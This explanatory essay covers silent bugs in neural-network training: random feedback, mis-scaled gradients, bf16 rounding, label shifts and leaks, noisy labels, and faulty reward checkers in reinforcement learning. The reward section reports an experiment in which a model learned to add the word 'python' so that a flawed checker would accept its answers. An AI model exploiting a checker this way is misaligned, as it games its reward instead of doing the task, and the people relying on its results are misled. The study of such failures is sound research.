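A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each part of the network through its own random matrix. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ImageNet with networks divided into three parts, using correct gradients within each part. A 32-layer ResNet reached 44.2% accuracy, against 69.2% with backpropagation, and a small vision transformer reached 0.7%, against 73.6%. Replacing each random matrix with a small trained network raised the ResNet's accuracy to 61.3% and the transformer's to 66.3%.

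Other methods come even closer to backpropagation by training the feedback to match the forward weights. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that one of them, the weight mirror, had an ImageNet error of 23.4% with a 50-layer ResNet, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. So a deep network apparently needs feedback related to its forward weights, but the feedback doesn't have to be an exact copy.

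Random feedback can also appear to train a network when it doesn't. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Feedback alignment reached 34.5% and direct feedback alignment 29.7%, compared with 60.7% for backpropagation. For both feedback methods, the average cosine between the learning signal and the true gradient was positive, which researchers usually take as a sign that the method works. But a network whose middle blocks stayed frozen at random values reached 34.9%, so training those blocks with feedback alignment didn't help, and training them with direct feedback alignment lowered accuracy.

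Part of the problem was averaging the cosine across blocks, because it can vary widely between them. In a related network under feedback alignment, the cosine was 0.95 in the deepest block and about 0.01 in the shallowest.

### Gradients of the wrong size

Few programmers now write the backward pass by hand, because software libraries derive it automatically. Errors can still enter when code combines gradients from many GPUs, and they often produce a gradient with the right direction but the wrong size. With Adam, such an error may have no effect.

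Adam's step for each parameter is

α × m / (√v + ε)

where m is now the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a bug multiplies every gradient by 8, m becomes 8 times larger and v becomes 64 times larger. The square root of v is then also 8 times larger, so the factor cancels. The paper that introduced the method, *Adam* (2014), lists this invariance among its advantages. *Unit Scaling* (2023) gives the exact conditions: each parameter can have its own factor, as long as the factor is positive and constant throughout training and ε is zero.

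The factor must be constant because m and v average over different numbers of steps, so they respond to a change in scale at different speeds. A factor that varies between training tokens also changes how much each token counts in the loss, which makes it an error in the objective.

In practice ε is typically 10⁻⁸, which shortens the step by only 1% if a parameter's gradients are steady at 10⁻⁶. But if a bug divides those gradients by 1,000, they fall to a tenth of ε, and the step shrinks to about one eleventh of its intended length.

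Even in correct code, gradients can become so small that Adam's ε affects the size of the updates. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that averaging over the batch could make gradients small enough for Adam to lose its invariance to gradient scale, and that a smaller ε prevented this. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), gradients in a model with 4.8 billion parameters shrank to about the default ε at a high learning rate, and lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reduces ε as networks become wider and deeper. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) removes ε by replacing the division in Adam's update with an arctangent function.

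Gradient clipping can spread an error to parameters whose own gradients are correct. Many training programs measure the length of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a limit, shrink every entry by the same factor. Suppose the correct gradient has length 1, the limit is also 1, and one group of parameters has a gradient of length 0.3. If an error multiplies that group's gradient by 8, the total length rises to about 2.6, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. Clipping then reduces every gradient in the network to 39% of its value. Adam would cancel a constant reduction, but this one changes from batch to batch.

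A wrongly scaled gradient can change the effect of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, depending on how the code applies the decay. AdamW, a common version of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate operation, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect the decay. Older code often adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam processes it. If the loss gradient is eight times too large, the decay is then eight times weaker relative to it.

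Plain SGD cancels nothing. An eightfold gradient has the same effect as an eightfold learning rate, which is enough to make many runs diverge.

Wen and colleagues found an error of exactly this size in training code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. The code used tensor parallelism to split the work of each layer across eight GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a gradient, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. For one set of normalization weights, the code then ran all-reduce again, which added eight copies of the total, so these weights received 8 times their gradient.

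The factor was positive and the same at every step, so Adam would cancel it almost entirely. Gradient clipping could still spread some of the error to the rest of the network, but probably not much, since normalization weights are a tiny share of a model's parameters. With plain SGD, the same bug would have multiplied the learning rate of these weights by 8. How much the bug matters therefore depends on the optimizer, which is set in a different part of the code.

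Leaving out an all-reduce is a different error, because each GPU then has only its own part of the sum. That part usually points in a different direction from the whole, which Adam can't correct. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports missing all-reduce operations among the silent errors in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training on many GPUs. Such errors may be slow to show in the loss curve. In one case, a bug in the lookup of word vectors took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to move the loss 3% away from that of a correct run. The paper's tool found it in under a minute by comparing the intermediate results of one step with those of a trusted program.

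### The missing division in word2vec

For years, word2vec had an unfixed gradient error that measurably worsened its results. The program, released in 2013, learns a vector for each word from ordinary text. One of its two methods, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the result to predict the word in the middle. For "the dog laughed", it predicts "dog" from the average of the vectors for "the" and "laughed".

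CBOW predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the C surrounding words. Each vector contributes 1/C of the average, so by the chain rule it should receive 1/C of the average's gradient. İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) found in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* that the original word2vec program and the libraries Gensim and fastText all left out this division. The surrounding words' vectors therefore received C times their correct gradient, while the separate vectors used for the predicted word received the correct one.

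İrsoy and colleagues proved that the faulty update still lowers the loss if the step is small enough. The update multiplies some entries of the gradient by C and the others by 1. Both factors are positive, so every entry keeps its sign and the angle between the faulty and correct gradients stays below 90 degrees. For typical settings, and assuming gradients of equal length for all the vectors, they calculated a cosine of 0.82, or an angle of about 35 degrees. This leaves two thirds of the progress guaranteed by the descent inequality.

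The vectors were good enough to use, and people blamed their weaknesses on CBOW itself. Word2vec's creators and later researchers reported that CBOW performed worse than skip-gram, the program's other method, which predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. When İrsoy and colleagues restored the division, CBOW's average score on five tests of word similarity and analogy rose from 64.7 to 68.9, above skip-gram's 66.0. On a test of finding names in text, the corrected vectors scored 87.8, Gensim's CBOW scored 84.4, and skip-gram scored about 88.

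The correction didn't help everywhere. Gensim's faulty vectors gave slightly better results in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With a much larger training text, the gain from the correction on the five word tests shrank to 1.5 points. Other researchers had tuned fastText's CBOW, trained it on web text, and obtained better results than with skip-gram.

Tuning probably hid part of the bug's effect. The best learning rate for Gensim's CBOW was 0.025, a third of the best rate for the corrected version. A lower rate compensates for the oversized updates, but it also makes the correct ones too small. Adam could have cancelled the error if C had been constant, but word2vec uses plain SGD and chooses the window size at random for each word.

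İrsoy and colleagues point out that a finite-difference check would have caught the mistake. The programmer changes one parameter slightly, divides the resulting change in the loss by the change in the parameter, and compares the result with the gradient the code computes. This works because a gradient has a known correct value, unlike a model's final accuracy.

### Updates lost to rounding

A correct gradient can also fail to change the weights. To save memory, many programs store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimizer adds 0.000005 to a weight of that size, the result rounds back to the old value. Thirteen such updates would add up to more than half the gap, enough to move the weight, but the program rounds after each one, so they never accumulate.

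Wen and colleagues found a training setup in which AdamW updated bf16 weights directly with a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

The percentage is roughly what one would expect from the format. Adam's steps are often close to the learning rate in size, and a step of 0.000005 can change only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude. If a model's weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, about 8% of them are that small.

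The remaining updates still lower the loss because they have the right sign. If all the intended changes are equally large, an update that keeps 8% of them has a cosine of 0.28 (√0.08) with the full update, which is an angle of about 74 degrees. Frankle and colleagues' experiments with frozen networks already showed how much training a small share of the parameters can achieve. People also typically use such a low learning rate to train a working model further, when they don't expect the loss to fall quickly.

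However, the damage grows during a run if the learning rate falls toward the end, as it does in most training schedules. As the steps shrink, rounding discards more of the updates, until hardly any weight can change, however large its gradient. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, apply the updates to that copy, and round only the values that the network uses in its calculations.

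## Off-by-one targets and leaked labels

Random feedback, oversized gradients and rounding all interfere with training on the right task. An error in how the code pairs inputs with labels instead changes the task, so the network has no fault to compensate for. It learns the altered task, often very well, and the loss curve accurately shows its progress on that task.

The simplest error of this kind misaligns the labels by one position. A language model's label at each position should be the next token. If the code shifts the labels one place too far, the model learns to predict the token after next. If the code doesn't shift them at all, each label is the token the model has just read, so the input contains the answer. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* lists this second mistake among its silent errors. In Anthropic's 2026 error, by contrast, the leak was from the model's reasoning to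 the code that scored it.

A very simple language gives exact numbers for both mistakes. Suppose it has two symbols, A and B, and each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. This is a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With correct labels, the best possible model gives a repeat a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is

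−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

If the labels are one step too far ahead, the model has to predict the symbol after next. That symbol differs from the current one when the chain switches exactly once in two steps, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The lowest possible loss is then

−0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18 ≈ 0.471

If the code doesn't move the labels, the model can copy its input and reach a loss of 0.

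An untrained model that gives both symbols a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. In all three runs, the loss starts at this value and then falls, so checking the starting loss can't distinguish the runs. The difference matters in use, when all three models have to predict the next symbol.

| Label in training | Lowest training loss | Loss on the next symbol in use |
|---|---|---|
| Next symbol | 0.325 | 0.325 |
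| Symbol after next | 0.471 | 0.350 |
| Current symbol | 0 | 0.69 or more |

The model that learned to predict two steps ahead does only slightly worse than the correct one, although the sequences it generates switch almost twice as often as they should. The copying model eventually does much worse. When its training loss is 0.105, it gives the symbol it has just read a probability of 0.9, which happens to make it the ideal predictor of the next symbol. Further training lowers the training loss but raises the loss on the next symbol, because the model gives a switch less and less probability. By the time it gives the symbol it has just read a probability of 0.999, its training loss is 0.001, but its loss on the next symbol is 0.692, about the same as guessing.

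Both errors do more damage in ordinary language than in this chain, because the same word seldom appears twice in a row. After "The kettle", the copying model would write "kettle kettle kettle", and a model trained to predict two steps ahead would tend to skip "is" and write "on".

### Conditional entropy

In general, the loss floor for a task with input X and label Y is the conditional entropy of Y given X:

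H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) ln p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the frequency of label y after input x in the data the code gives the network. The sum covers every pair of input and label, and the result measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. Misplaced labels follow a rule the network can learn, while randomly wrong labels only add noise.

If a leak adds a variable Z to the input, this floor changes from H(Y|X) to H(Y|X, Z), which is never higher. Shifting the labels one position too far can raise the floor but not lower it, because predicting the token after next amounts to predicting the next token without seeing the most recent one. In both cases the loss still falls during training, as long as the input contains some information about the label.

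A loss that is too high or too low would reveal the error if we knew the lowest loss achievable with correct labels, but nobody knows that value for real text. A total leak is still easy to recognise because no model trained without leaked labels has a loss near zero on ordinary text. Labels that are too far ahead are harder to detect because a difficult dataset or a weak model could produce the same loss.

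### Labels shifted twice, or not at all

Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to train language models, makes it easy to shift the labels twice. Its models shift the labels by one position internally, so the data code should pass them an unshifted copy of the input. A programmer who doesn't know this may well shift the labels first, because next-token prediction requires a shift. Either shift alone would be correct, but together they train the model to predict the token after the next one.

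In *Where does the Transformers do the target text shifting in causal LM?*, the forum user mk6 asked where the library shifts the targets, having found no documentation of it. Another user replied that they had made this mistake while fine-tuning a German version of GPT-2, and that the loss had not fallen at all after 50,000 samples. With the Markov chain, the loss falls despite the error. The post gives no loss values, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but a longer run might have shown a fall, since even the token after next is partly predictable.

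The library itself once had the opposite error. With an option called label smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to wrong tokens, the training program computed the loss outside the model and didn't shift the labels. Anyone who switched on this seemingly unrelated option was training the model to repeat its input, until a change titled *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother* corrected the error.

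A double shift can also expose the answer if it moves the outputs instead of the labels. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from their own work, where two alignment steps, each correct by itself, together revealed one future token. They found two other leaks in the same project, and none of the three caused an obvious anomaly in the usual training records.

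### Leaks at a few positions

A partial leak is harder to notice than a total one. Suppose the input contains the answer at 5% of positions and the model can identify those positions. Its loss falls to zero there and stays the same elsewhere. If the affected positions are of average difficulty, the overall loss falls by 5%, from 0.325 to 0.309 in the Markov chain.

An improvement of that size would look like a very good research result. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) lowered a language model's loss from 2.687 to 2.620 with a new method for assigning tokens to experts. They equate this 2.5% reduction to reaching the same performance with 1.6 times fewer training tokens. A leak at 5% of positions would have looked like an improvement twice as large.

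The model's generated text would not raise suspicion either, because the model has learned the intended task at the other 95% of positions. It writes normally, and its loss in use returns to 0.325. A total leak ruins the model but is obvious from the first generated sentence, whereas a partial leak of this kind does the model little damage and mainly corrupts the measurement of its quality.

Leaked labels can do a lot of harm to research because they improve results, whereas most bugs make results worse and so give engineers a reason to look for them. Researchers who try many variants and keep the one with the lowest loss will tend to select the variant that leaks.

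A leak lowers the loss more if the model can detect where it occurs. Suppose the code adds an extra symbol to every input in the Markov chain, and this symbol is the answer at 5% of positions and random at the rest. If nothing marks the leaked positions, the lowest achievable loss falls only from 0.3251 to 0.3246, because the model can't distinguish the few leaked answers from the many random symbols.

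### Future tokens in expert-choice routing

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, demonstrated a partial leak in a published design. In most mixture-of-experts models, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it, and some experts end up with far more work than others. In expert choice, a design from 2022, each expert instead takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens from a pool. This makes the workload perfectly even, but whether an expert processes a token depends partly on later tokens.

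For example, suppose an expert processes the higher-scoring token of every two, and it scores "stove" highest, then "the", then "roof". In "the stove" it processes "stove", and in "the roof" it processes "the". The expert changes the vector of any token it processes, so the vector for "the" depends on which noun comes next, and later layers can use it to predict that noun.

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information these assignments could carry. If each token goes to K experts on average, and R is K divided by the total number of experts, one layer can leak more than

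K log₂((1 − R)/R)

bits per token. With 16 experts and a K of 2, this is 5.6 bits, so nine layers could leak over 50. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

Sun and colleagues showed that this calculation is too pessimistic for real hardware. Taking the highest-scoring tokens is equivalent to taking all tokens above some threshold, so a token's own score and the threshold determine whether the expert takes it. If the computer stores the threshold in 16 bits, each expert can leak at most 16 bits to the entire pool. For nine layers of 16 experts, that comes to at most 4.5 bits per token in a pool of 512 tokens, but only 0.3 in a pool of 8,192. The leak could still matter a great deal in the smaller pool, since the loss of the models in these two papers is only about 3 to 4 bits per token.

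Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the pool. With pools of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss was about 10% lower than with larger pools. As a control, they shuffled the tokens before dividing them into pools, so that a token no longer shared a pool with its immediate successors. This largely removed the drop, which is good evidence that it came from the model using information about future tokens rather than from some other effect of small pools.

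When the model generates text, the later tokens don't exist yet, so the experts can't rank them. To measure the effect of removing these tokens, Sun and colleagues trained expert-choice models with various pool sizes and evaluated them with fixed thresholds, which require no later tokens. With pools of 512,000 tokens, the loss was 2.840 in training and 2.843 in evaluation. With pools of about 2,000, it rose from 2.874 in training to 2.910 in evaluation. Sun and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the noisy thresholds of small pools. The experiment doesn't separate noise from leaked information, but in either case the training loss understated the model's loss in use.

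Expert choice works as its designers intended, so it is not an implementation error, but an accidental dependence on later tokens would have the same effect.

### Answers in the batch statistics

Batch normalization can leak answers between training examples. It uses the mean and spread of the whole batch, so the output for one image depends on the others.

He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, encountered this problem with MoCo, a contrastive learning method for training an image network without labels. MoCo takes two random crops of the same photograph, and the network has to match the first to the second among many crops of other photographs. The matching has no practical use, but it should teach the network features that are useful for other tasks.

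The training ran on several GPUs, each of which normalised its own share of the batch. Without a countermeasure, a GPU normalised both crops of a photograph with the same group of images. The wrong candidates came from earlier batches, so the network could use the group's statistics to identify the right one. Its matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, while the accuracy of a simple classifier that used its features soon began to fall. Kaiming He and colleagues solved the problem by shuffling the second crops among the GPUs, so that the two crops of a photograph no longer shared their statistics.

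Others found the same leak in related methods. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) trained networks to predict some patches of an image from others, and batch normalization made the large networks worse at later tasks. The paper suggests the batch statistics offered a trivial solution. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that, in a version of this method for speech, batch normalization leaked information between past and future parts of a recording. Both projects replaced batch normalization with a normalization that doesn't share statistics this way.

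Leaked information can make a network much less accurate in use. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) examined Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in photographs by classifying many candidate regions in each photograph. When each GPU held regions from a single photograph during training, the batch statistics leaked information between regions. The trained network scored 30.7 on a standard measure of detection accuracy when fixed averages replaced those statistics, as they do in use. Shuffling the regions among the GPUs during training raised the score to 41.7.

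### Why validation data do not reveal a leak

A model that uses a leak learns a rule about where to find the answer instead of memorising examples. The rule also works on validation data if the same code prepares it, so validation loss falls along with training loss. The gap between them, the usual sign of overfitting, stays small.

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* describes an experiment that leaked label information deliberately. An image classifier was trained on batches of 32 photographs, with two from each of 16 classes. Every photograph had one partner with the same label, and the network learned to use this through the batch statistics. It also made good predictions on validation photographs if the batches followed the same pattern. When the same validation photographs were batched randomly, or fixed averages replaced the batch statistics, the results looked like severe overfitting.

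He and colleagues found MoCo's leak because they also tested the features on a different task, where the shortcut didn't help. The equivalent test for a language model is generating text one token at a time, as it will in use, because a token that doesn't exist yet can't leak.

### Leakage in published science

Errors of this kind have affected hundreds of published papers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiled reviews of studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their list, from May 2024 on the web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, draws on 41 reviews from 30 fields and includes 648 affected papers.

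The survey counts more as leakage than a path from the answer to the model's input. Many of the papers had no separate test data, repeated training examples in the test data, or processed the two sets together. Others used an input that stood in for the answer and would not be available when making a real prediction. The survey covers simpler kinds of machine learning as well as neural networks.

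The survey's total does not indicate how common leakage is in science, because it includes only fields where somebody looked for errors. The share of affected papers also varied widely, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an AI Snake Oil article by the researchers who did the survey, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields found leakage in most of the studies they sampled.

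Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the code behind prominent papers on predicting civil wars. Four of the papers reported that complex models outperformed logistic regression. All four had leaks, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors.

### Testing for leaks directly

A leak is easier to find by testing what the output depends on than by looking at the loss. Kim and colleagues run the model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compare the results layer by layer. In a correct next-token model, the difference at earlier positions is exactly zero. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests a similar test with gradients, where the gradient of an output with respect to any later input should be zero.

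To evaluate their test, Kim and colleagues inserted 192 leaks into eight public models. The test found all of them and identified the right layer each time. The more common check, confirming that the attention mask is correct, found none because the leaks were in the layers' outputs and left the mask unchanged. Comparing only the model's final outputs detected leaks just as well but couldn't show which layer they were in.

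A similar test in *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) replaces one example in a batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. It revealed a bug in timm, a popular library of image models, where the GCViT model's predictions for an image depended on the other images in the batch.

*Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the labels within a batch and trains the model briefly. The model can't predict shuffled labels from the text, so a perplexity near 1 (a loss near zero) must come from a leak. However, the test only works if the shuffled labels themselves reach the model. If the input contains the original next token, that token no longer matches the label after shuffling, and the test misses the leak.

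Kim and colleagues also found a real leak in the transformers library's code for two language models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both models process text in chunks, and an error in three lines of code let information from later chunks reach earlier positions. Correcting those lines eliminated the leak. The error is in the slower code that runs when certain optional GPU programs are missing. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version, so their finding doesn't show that either model had the leak during its original training. However, the leak affects anyone who evaluates or fine-tunes the models with the slower code.

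The leak appears only in texts longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H. Kim and colleagues used 48-token texts in their first round of tests, and both models would have passed at that length.

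## Noisy labels and wrong rewards that still bring gains

Unlike misaligned labels, labels that are wrong at random give a network no rule to learn, and with enough data their effects largely cancel.

Suppose a bug gives a share ε of the examples a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes. With K classes, an image of a 4 then has the label "4" with probability 1 − ε and each other label with probability ε/(K − 1). The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. The true class therefore remains the model's first choice as long as

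1 − ε > ε/(K − 1)

which simplifies to

ε < (K − 1)/K

When fewer than 50% of labels are wrong with two classes, or fewer than 90% with ten, the errors change the best classifier's confidence but not its answers. With ten classes and 30% wrong labels, an ideal model gives the right digit a probability of 0.7 even when the image is clear, and the lowest possible loss rises from 0 to 1.27.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues came close to the threshold at which the true label is no longer the most common. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trained network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so about 89% of the labels were wrong. Each digit had its true label 10.9% of the time and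 each wrong label 9.9% of the time.

A run like this can work even if its loss curve looks flat on validation data with the same errors. An ideal model would have a loss of 2.3022 on that data, compared with 2.3026 for guessing.

Averaging out so many errors takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 labels for similar images of a 4, the expected counts are about 109 fours and 99 of each of the other digits, but chance typically shifts that difference of 10 by about 14. With 100,000 labels, the expected difference is 990 and the typical shift is only 144.

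The threshold applies when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the labelling code writes "9" for 60% of the 4s and makes no other mistakes, only about 6% of all labels are wrong. But "9" is now the most common label for a 4, so the network learns to classify every 4 as a 9, and more data labelled this way reinforces the error.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold. Language models now learn much of their mathematics and programming from verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The checker can have bugs too, such as rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

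Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

E[reward] = FPR + J × c, where J = TPR − FPR

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that ignores the answer, and −1 for one that swaps the two rewards. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi list for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, give a J of about 0.90 for a rule-based checker and 0.50 for a language model used as a checker.

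Most experiments on this subject use GRPO, which generates a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the FPR term, which is the same for every answer, so only J separates correct answers from wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the average results for correct and wrong answers differ by 2 with a perfect checker and by 1.2 with one that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

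Learning should therefore slow down as J falls, stop when J is zero, and go backward when J is negative. Although Adam compensates for gradients of the wrong size, it cannot make up for this slowdown, because a lower J shrinks the average gradient without shrinking its random variation.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps and randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

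| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at a J of zero, as predicted, but the results did not depend on J alone. The two checkers with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The collapse at −0.1 was also much faster than such a small J would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and gave a reward of zero, lowering J further.

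Their theory also predicts that any J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, but the experiment was too short to test this. If training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the theory instead predicts that the final accuracy depends on J.

In other experiments, tolerance for random errors varied between models. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions (an average J of 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

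How the errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 5. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, their rewards are equal and the group produces no update. Reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no update. Reversing just one gives the group a small but nonzero standard deviation, so GRPO strongly lowers the probability of that correct answer.

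The formula assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Real errors often depend on some other feature of the answer, which a model can learn to produce. In work covered by the survey, Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. If few wrong answers contain the word at first, J starts high and falls as the model learns to use the word.

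In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined ordinary unit tests that accept some wrong programs, and found that training did not amplify these errors. The weak tests raised the reward in training by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. Nearly half of the unearned reward went to programs with real bugs.

Errors in the answer key are more harmful. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. On mathematics, replacing 10% of the answer key with wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered them by 9.8 points.

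Replacing the whole key with wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. In 2025, a model trained this way improved by 24 points, although the formula predicts a collapse. With a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so J is below zero on every question.

### The spurious-rewards experiments

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that result in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

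| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Before training, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model to find the most common one. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems where that answer was incorrect. The coin-flip reward gave each answer a 1 with probability 0.5. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 eventually brought gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every answer got the same reward, which produces no update.

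The gains depended on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse with random, incorrect or format-only rewards. OLMo2 improved significantly only with correct rewards.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, correct rewards clearly helped more than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of less than about 2 points may be due to chance.

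A coin flip has a J of zero and contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model, the training algorithm or the test.

### Behaviour already present from pretraining

Shao and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the model's behavior before the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its answers on MATH-500, although it could not run the code and wrote its own prediction of the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with incorrect, random or format-only rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more.

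If the model's accuracy had stayed constant both on answers with code and on answers without it, raising the share with code from 65% to 95% would have added about 10 points. This is roughly half of the gain from random rewards, so the increased use of code explains much of the improvement but probably not all. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

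Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code directly, by starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The difference helps explain why the gains did not carry over to other model families. Most of the Llama and OLMo2 models wrote no code, and the one OLMo2 model that often did was less accurate when it used code.

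When only answers without the word "python" could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping. The reward for wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so it must also have encouraged something else. That may have been avoiding repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math models often repeat themselves and a reward for not doing so also raised their scores.

The low starting score made such gains easier. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin filler text before each problem, the untrained model scored 68.8%, almost as high as after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' paper, for measuring gains from baselines that were too low. They argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without any training.

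Correct rewards also increased the model's use of code at first, but code use declined later in training as the model became better at solving problems in plain language. Correct rewards therefore seem to have done more than bring out a habit the model already had.

### A bias from clipping

The fact that a model already has a useful habit doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen it. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping, a rule in GRPO, upsets this balance.

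Unlike gradient clipping, GRPO's clipping depends on how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answers. The algorithm typically makes several updates with the same batch of answers, eight in these experiments. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further downward pushes.

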